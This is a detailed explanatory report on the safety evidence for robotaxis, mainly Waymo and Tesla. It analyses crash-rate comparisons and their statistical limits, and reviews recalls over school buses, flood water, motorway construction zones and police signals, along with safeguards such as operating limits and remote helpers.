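The average human driver is a fairly easy benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring self-driving fleets, summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also used a stricter benchmark. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

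Waymo told Axios that its peer-reviewed research showed ten times fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), however, that mileage comes from an earlier edition of Waymo's safety page, with data to September 2025. The newest peer-reviewed crash study that Waymo lists on the page, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Reviewers have therefore checked the method but not the latest results, which outsiders can check using the underlying data that Waymo publishes.

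### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The data cover San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives the figure as roughly 65 percent and the period as last year, but neither matches IIHS's own page.

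Until a rule change in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers usually report only injuries or damage above about $1,000. To make the two sets of crash reports comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard.

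Those included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's count, its rate is about 60 to 76 percent lower. The method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

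The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90 percent on Waymo's page, but the two comparisons used different methods. IIHS included crashes without injuries and covered earlier years, while Waymo's benchmark includes unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

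Both sources help show whether cautious software leads to rear-end collisions, as in the near-miss with the van. Teoh and colleagues found that even if Waymo's software brakes oddly, its cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often per mile than human-driven ones. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often. Front-to-rear crashes are still the largest group in Waymo's newer data, with 88 of about 183 injury crashes, and the reduction for these crashes is only 48 percent.

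These results do not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 comparison in San Francisco, found that driverless cars from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, had significantly more crashes per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's had fewer.

### Nine Tesla crashes in 500,000 miles

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and had reported nine crashes to NHTSA by the end of November. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, read the fleet's mileage off a chart in Tesla's earnings report as about 500,000 miles, or about one crash every 55,000 miles. Boshouwers explains in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Electrek compared this with one human crash every 200,000 miles, a figure adjusted for unreported crashes. Many outlets then repeated that Tesla's taxis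 crash four times as often as people.

Nine crashes are too few for a precise rate. Given chance variation, the true rate could be anywhere from one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 121,000. Boshouwers said it might be a sign of progress that only two of the nine happened in the last two months, but CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports five more in December and January. The mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) gives 700,000 paid miles through November, which would lower the rate to one crash every 78,000 miles.

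Which crashes are counted matters more. Tesla's nine include hitting an animal and backing into something at 6 miles per hour. Many human drivers would never report such crashes, and the adjustment may not fully account for them. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* cites Electrek's figure for Waymo on the same kind of count, one crash every 98,000 miles. By that count Waymo would crash twice as often as people, but IIHS found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than people when it compared similar crashes.

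If the 22 percent share from IIHS applied to Tesla, about two of the nine crashes would be police-reportable. Human drivers in the institute's four cities would also have had about two such crashes in 500,000 miles. This is only an illustration, since Tesla's share may be higher under the newer reporting rules. Even a count of exactly two would be consistent with a Tesla crash rate anywhere from about one-eighth of the human rate to three and a half times that rate.

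Tesla's human safety monitors presumably prevented some crashes, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Waymo had the same problem when it drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators, and its 2020 paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, counted simulated collisions along with real ones. Tesla could also simulate what its software would have done without each intervention. Some crashes are also weak evidence about the software because remote operators were driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports at least two such crashes, one in July 2025 and one in January 2026.

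The early record therefore gives no good reason to think Tesla's taxis were safer than human drivers, but it does not support the fourfold figure either. A later report, EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), describes two incidents between mid-June and mid-July. In both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. Neither count gives a crash rate without the miles driven.

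American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show, for example, that a relatively small share of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but the mix would be the same if every type of crash became twice as frequent.

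### New cities, new seasons and rare events

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets they have used so far. It also gives some reason to expect good results in similar cities. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas reported, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. In Atlanta, the newest of the five, Waymo's rate is 0.81 and the human rate is 6.44.

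But none of the five has much snow, and Waymo is preparing to carry passengers in Denver. If its cars had ten times as many injury crashes per mile on snow as on dry roads, and snow made up one mile in a thousand of the current record, the overall rate would be less than 1 percent higher than the dry-road rate, and nobody would notice the difference. In a city where a tenth of winter miles were on snow, the winter rate would be nearly double the dry-road rate.

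The page also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and gives no separate rate for deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million miles without a death that are needed, by the rule of three, to show a human-level death rate. However, those miles combine many software versions.

Recent data can reveal some faults in a new version. Between March and June 2026, Waymo added roughly 50 million miles to its total. At its average rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance. If a release doubled that rate, the increase to about 68 crashes in a quarter would be easy to detect. Waymo would average about half a serious crash over the same distance, so a doubling of the serious crash rate could go unnoticed for years.

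Waymo's cars have probably never encountered some hazards. If a situation arises once in a billion miles, there is a 76 percent chance that the cars have not encountered it in 271 million. Events that affect the whole fleet at once are a bigger concern. If Waymo's software mishandled an earthquake and 55 serious crashes resulted in one afternoon, the total would rise from three to 58, the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

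### Harm without a crash

Crash rates leave out harm that a driverless car causes without a collision. If a car blocks an ambulance for three minutes, the patient may die, but the company will record only more miles without a crash. NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics also leave out cars that block bike lanes or pass stopped school buses.

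Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data count human-driven vehicles the same way. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a tree, the crash does not count against Waymo. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out a type of harm that may be more common with driverless cars, since they can stop in places where few people would.

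A better measure for emergency scenes would divide the number of obstructions, or the minutes of delay, by the number of encounters with emergency vehicles. A fleet that caused ten obstructions in a million miles but met only 50 emergency vehicles would have obstructed one in five of them, even though its rate per mile would look low. Companies could count obstructions and encounters from their recordings. A human benchmark would be harder to obtain because nobody routinely records how often human drivers obstruct emergency vehicles.

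### How much simulation contributed

Waymo's low crash rate cannot show how much simulation or fleet recordings contributed to it, because it also reflects the company's sensors, maps and choice of streets. Waymo's cars also have no human driver who might be drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A robotaxi that mostly obeyed speed limits and traffic lights might have fewer crashes than the average driver even if its developers used little simulation.

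Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't solve this, because the companies differ in all these respects. A useful comparison would change only the training data. A developer could train two copies of the same software version with the same computing budget, one with generated dangerous scenes and the other with ordinary recordings in their place. If both passed the safety review, the developer could assign them at random to cars in the same city and compare their crashes.

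At Waymo's current injury rate, such a trial would need about 150 million miles across the two groups, or about nine months of driving at the fleet's recent pace, to have a good chance of detecting that one copy had half as many injury crashes as the other. Detecting a difference of 20 percent would take about a billion miles, or more than five years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. Counting near-collisions or hard braking would give an answer sooner, but only if fewer of those events means fewer injuries.

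This trial would measure what simulation adds to training, but not how well simulated tests catch faults before release. To measure that, engineers could put known faults into copies of the software, such as failing to respond to a police officer's raised hand, and run the copies through the usual tests without releasing them. If the simulator caught 90 of 100 such faults and replayed fleet recordings caught 60, the developer would know how well each kind of test catches those faults.

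## Failures that reached the public road

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five safety recalls for driving faults in released software. In the United States, a recall begins when a manufacturer formally tells NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and explains how it plans to fix them. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so it can carry out a recall by sending them new software or by changing where and when they may drive.

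| Fault | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving off too early beside a stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software in November 2025, which NHTSA is now reviewing |
| Driving into flood water on faster roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Tighter operating limits, with software still in development at the time of filing |
| Entering motorway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | New software in June 2026 |
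| Driving in closed motorway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No motorway driving, with software still in development |
| Driving off after an officer's signal to stop | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software from September to November 2026 |

Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, and explains in them what its software did wrong but not which tests the software had passed. Outsiders therefore have to infer whether more clips or more simulation would have exposed a fault.

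### Flood water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

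The car had already detected the water, so a better camera would not have prevented this. The error was the decision to slow down instead of stopping. Waymo says its software could make that decision on faster roads, but does not say why. Perhaps the software weighed the water against the risk of the car being hit from behind if it stopped on such a road.

Fleet clips could have exposed this fault, because the software already produced the two signals that a trigger would need, a warning of deep water and a car that kept moving. But flood clips can also be misleading training examples. A clip of a car safely crossing ten centimetres of water looks like good driving, and the surface may look the same when the water is half a metre deep.

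In simulation, engineers could put water on a 40 mph road and check whether the car stops. Waymo's February demonstration of its World Model included a flooded street, but this does not show that Waymo had tested its cars' behaviour on flooded roads. Such a model may not calculate whether the water would carry the car away. A test that counts only collisions will pass a simulated car that drives through half a metre of water without hitting anything, so someone has to specify beforehand that entering deep water is a failure.

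On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but required an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy. The new limits apparently did not keep every car off flooded roads. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

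### Thirteen cars in motorway construction zones

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs marking closed motorway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with such closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

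In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the May events happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards over staying out of the zone, or both.

Fleet clips are well suited to fixing poor recognition, because cones and closure signs are common. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out that construction zones are a daily feature of American motorways, where Waymo had offered rides since November 2025. Wrong priorities are harder to find in recordings, because they matter only when a closure coincides with another hazard, such as a lorry braking ahead of the car while cones line the next lane. A simulator can produce that combination thousands of times, with different gaps between the cones, so it could probably have exposed the wrong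 priorities if engineers had thought to combine closures with other hazards.

The seven cars ran the same software, so a mistake by one was likely to recur in any other car that met the same cones. Treating them as seven independent failures would overstate how much they reveal about the software's other weaknesses. The shared software would also have let Waymo close that stretch of road on all the other cars' maps if Waymo had learned of the first car's error within minutes. Waymo has not published when the seven cars entered it.

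Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to motorways on 25 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be inside one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo has not said how far its cars drove on motorways in either period, so these counts cannot be converted into crash or error rates. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

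California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. The department cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, and stressed that this had happened after Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo then stopped driverless motorway service in other states too. The company attributes the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances and says it is still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

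Waymo has the recordings to test whether the June repair failed, by running the November software through the spring scenes in simulation. If the software still drives between the same cones, the repair failed. If it passes, the repair worked but was too narrow, as Do and colleagues warn that repairs can be. Waymo has not published a result.

The department also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to get past police who were holding back motorway traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that Californians call this police manoeuvre a traffic break. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. Hogan was confused by the first one he encountered, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

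Cars driving in California must have recorded many traffic breaks. However, drivers who slow gently set off few triggers, so a fleet that keeps only triggered clips may have discarded most of those recordings. An engineer who has never lived in California might not think to simulate a traffic break either.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping but driving off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a bad interaction between two parts of the software. One part made the car move if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. This caused no such trouble until the 20 August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting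 car as blocking the bus.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written after the recall, Koopman asks whether the fault was old or new. He argues that a new fault would undermine safety claims based on many miles, because different software drove most of those miles. This objection applies here because, by Waymo's account, earlier versions had stayed stopped beside school buses. Their good record was therefore no guide to the August release.

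Existing methods had a better chance of catching this fault than any of the others. Waymo could have run the new software on recordings of an older version waiting correctly beside a bus, and checked whether the new software still planned to wait. A simple open-loop test would have been enough, as long as the recordings included the kind of traffic that the new software predicted wrongly. Lee's search is designed for the same purpose, and looks for scenes in which a new version fails and the old one does not. Waymo does not say whether it ran such tests on the August release.

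Fleet monitoring eventually caught the fault. In the first known case, which Waymo identified later, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on 22 September and then drove on. Engineers noticed in October that such events were becoming more frequent, and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

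On 20 November the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began. Five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

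In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a test, and Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total had reached 24.

Hafezizadeh described the session as a software test, and Waymo has not said whether it used the recordings of the buses to train its software. Even if it did, the cars that passed buses soon afterwards may have been running software finished before the session. The car park may also have been the wrong place to record, because the fault arose when the software misjudged whether the car was blocking other vehicles, and seven buses in a car park do not reproduce a busy street.

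Some cars were still running the old software until 17 November, which may explain several of the five violations after Waymo's assurance, but it cannot explain those in December and January.

At least one January violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

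In this case the car stopped correctly, and its software had not classified it as being in the bus's way. It sent a sensible question to a human helper, who gave the wrong answer. More clips of school buses would help only if they made the software confident enough not to ask. A simulation in which helpers always answer correctly would have recorded a pass. To find this weakness, Waymo would have to test the helpers, for instance by showing them recordings of buses and counting the wrong answers.

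In November 2026 NHTSA began a formal review of the November 2025 fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA withheld the total incident count from its public filing, and that opening a review is not a finding against the company.

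The Austin district knew of 16 violations by 18 November 2025, which gives some idea of that total. If NHTSA counted all of these, it must have counted at least about as many later ones, but Austin added only five between 20 November and mid-January. In that case, many of the later incidents must have happened after mid-January or in other cities. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority of later incidents does not mean that the cars got worse.

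The Austin figures also don't show a clear improvement in the first two months. The district recorded 1.5 violations a week until 20 November, then five in the next eight weeks. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the rate fell to one per school week, a drop that could easily be chance. The school-bus record is therefore evidence of a slow fix and at least one human error. NHTSA still has to determine whether the software repair also failed.

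Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. School Transportation News reports that cameras on the district's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At the pace of the first five months, Waymo's cars would make about 45 in a school year, or 0.6 percent of that number. Waymo has not published its share of the traffic that met the buses. If that share was below 0.6 percent, its cars did worse than human drivers, as Koopman says, but his factor of ten requires a share of about 0.06 percent.

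### Police officers and the "edge case" label

The recall for officers' signals closely resembles the scene with the officer in the smoke. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car news site's summary of the filing, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

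The car had recognised and obeyed the gesture, but it stopped obeying once it lost sight of the officer, even though the instruction still applied. Testing the software on single images of officers would not reveal this failure, and neither would a clip that ended when the officer disappeared from view. Engineers could easily simulate a bus passing between the car and the officer. But a simulator with a short visual memory, such as OmniDreams, might redraw the officer in a different pose after the bus passed, which would change the instruction mid-test.

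Two months after the crash, NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a pattern of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this inability a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 also uses for such a weakness. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", rejecting the industry's usual label.

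Morrison gives no figures, but arithmetic supports his claim. If a car meets an officer directing traffic once every 100,000 miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year will meet one about every eight years. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet 20 every week. The company therefore has plenty of chances to record these encounters and build tests from them, even though they are rare for each car.

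Some emergency scenes are harder to prepare for than others. A developer can collect clips of flares and cones, but other scenes require something the car cannot do. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written digest of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a grass fire beside a Californian motorway in August 2025. Police told drivers to reverse out, but a Waymo car could not do so. A remote helper called the emergency number, and an officer spent about half an hour moving the car by hand. More recordings of grass fires would not have helped unless Waymo had also made the car able to reverse along a motorway.

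Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that NHTSA had not opened a formal defect investigation into emergency scenes when Morrison wrote his letter. He asked instead for meetings with the developers by the end of July. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it is also drafting guidance and has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles. A standard would be more useful than the letter if it specified, for example, how long a car must keep obeying an officer it can no longer see.

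Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, Engadget reports. One of them had driven into an active emergency. Clips of smoke would probably have helped, but Zoox's fleet is small. If each of its cars drove as far as each of Waymo's, a hundred of them would record one smoky scene for every 40 recorded by Waymo's 4,000. A company of Zoox's size therefore depends more on simulated smoke, which has to be realistic enough to affect the sensors as real smoke would.

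Tesla's driving software also faced a federal investigation over its performance in reduced visibility. The investigation does not prove a defect, but it points to a limit of fleet clips. A network can learn from more recordings of fog only if the cameras captured some sign of the hazard. If a pedestrian is invisible in the images, the software has to detect that visibility is too poor and slow down. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

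### When many cars fail together

Some failures appear only when many cars are in the same place. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that Waymo's cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave and some people were stuck behind them for more than three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those caught fire.

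A car that drives over a firework has failed to recognise it or to treat it as dangerous, and clips or simulated fireworks could help with that. The blocked junctions are a different problem, because waiting for pedestrians to clear is reasonable for one car but can stop traffic when 20 cars do it in the same few streets. A simulation that puts one Waymo car among simulated human drivers will not show this, so engineers would have to fill the simulated streets with copies of their own software. The fireworks take place every year, so they had an obvious date to prepare for.

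In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road because of what Engadget calls a system malfunction. If a component or server failed, the older standard, ISO 26262, covers that kind of fault, and no collection of unusual traffic scenes would have revealed it. Developers look for such faults by cutting connections or switching off components and watching how the vehicles respond.

### Which failures become public

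Published failures are a selected sample because someone has to witness or record a failure before it can be reported. Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, so it could document Waymo's cars passing them illegally even when no bystander was filming. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing the passes. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass 20 buses in each of two cities. If cameras record 90 percent of the passes in one city and bystanders catch 5 percent in the other, the public hears of 18 cases in the first city and one in the second.

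Regulators partly depend on the same chance. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the school-bus investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Waymo had recorded its first known case more than three weeks earlier. Investigators may take much longer to notice a fault that leaves no striking video, such as a car repeatedly hesitating in front of an ambulance.

The sample also leaves out every fault that clips or simulation caught before release, so it cannot show what share of faults the two methods miss. Waymo's fleet is 40 times as large as Zoox's and should encounter far more problems, so its long list of recalls does not show that its cars are worse. The cases can show how particular errors got past a company's tests, and a single well-documented failure is useful for that.

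### Safeguards for faults that testing missed

Developers also need safeguards that limit the harm from faults they have not found. The car can check its own situation, the company can restrict where it drives, and a person can help remotely.

An onboard check works only if the car also responds strongly enough. The car in San Antonio detected the dangerous water but only slowed down. The car in Austin did better on 12 January, because it detected its own uncertainty and waited for an answer. The car that lost sight of the officer apparently did not detect that any information was missing. Waymo's June software added a check that slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about a seventh of the braking distance it needs at 65, so slowing down protects workers even if the software never confirms the cones.

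Braking for a detected hazard is the last of these checks, and it can come too late. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but struck the child, who suffered minor injuries. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 3.6 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour, and 1.2 metres from 10 miles per hour. The investigators therefore have to consider both how quickly the car reacted and whether it should have been driving more slowly before the child appeared. Simulating more such encounters would help the developer choose that speed, but someone still has to decide how much delay is acceptable outside a school.

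Narrowing the operating limits is the fastest remedy because the company can act before it understands the fault. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions on the day of the incident, whereas the school-bus repair took eight weeks from the first known case. But a limit protects only against conditions that the company can predict. Waymo can map a planned closure in Phoenix in advance, but it can't predict where police will begin a traffic break.

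The company also has to be willing to lose business. Austin's demand would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for just over eight hours each school day. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the district's bus-tracking software to avoid buses. Either could have protected the children while Waymo worked on a fix, but Koopman knows of no sign that Waymo tried them.

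Remote helpers add human judgement, but they can be slow or make mistakes. Remote help worked well after the collision in Santa Monica, where a helper called the emergency number and guided the car to the kerb. In Austin the helper gave a wrong answer, and at the grass fire the helper could not make the car do what the police wanted. Axios predicts that companies will need either better technology for emergency scenes or more remote staff who can move cars out of the way.

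The number of staff matters most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes.

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer. On average, about eight helpers are busy. If the power fails and each car asks every two minutes, the company needs 250 helpers. With only 20 on duty, most of the cars will be stopped waiting for an answer, even if every answer is correct. A developer can find this weakness by simulating the whole fleet and its control room, but not by testing one car at a time.

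Restrictions also reduce what the company can learn. While Waymo's driverless cars stay off motorways, they record no closed lanes there. Waymo says it will continue motorway tests with specialists behind the wheel. But a good specialist will take over before the car drives between the cones, so Waymo will have to simulate what the new software would have done by itself.
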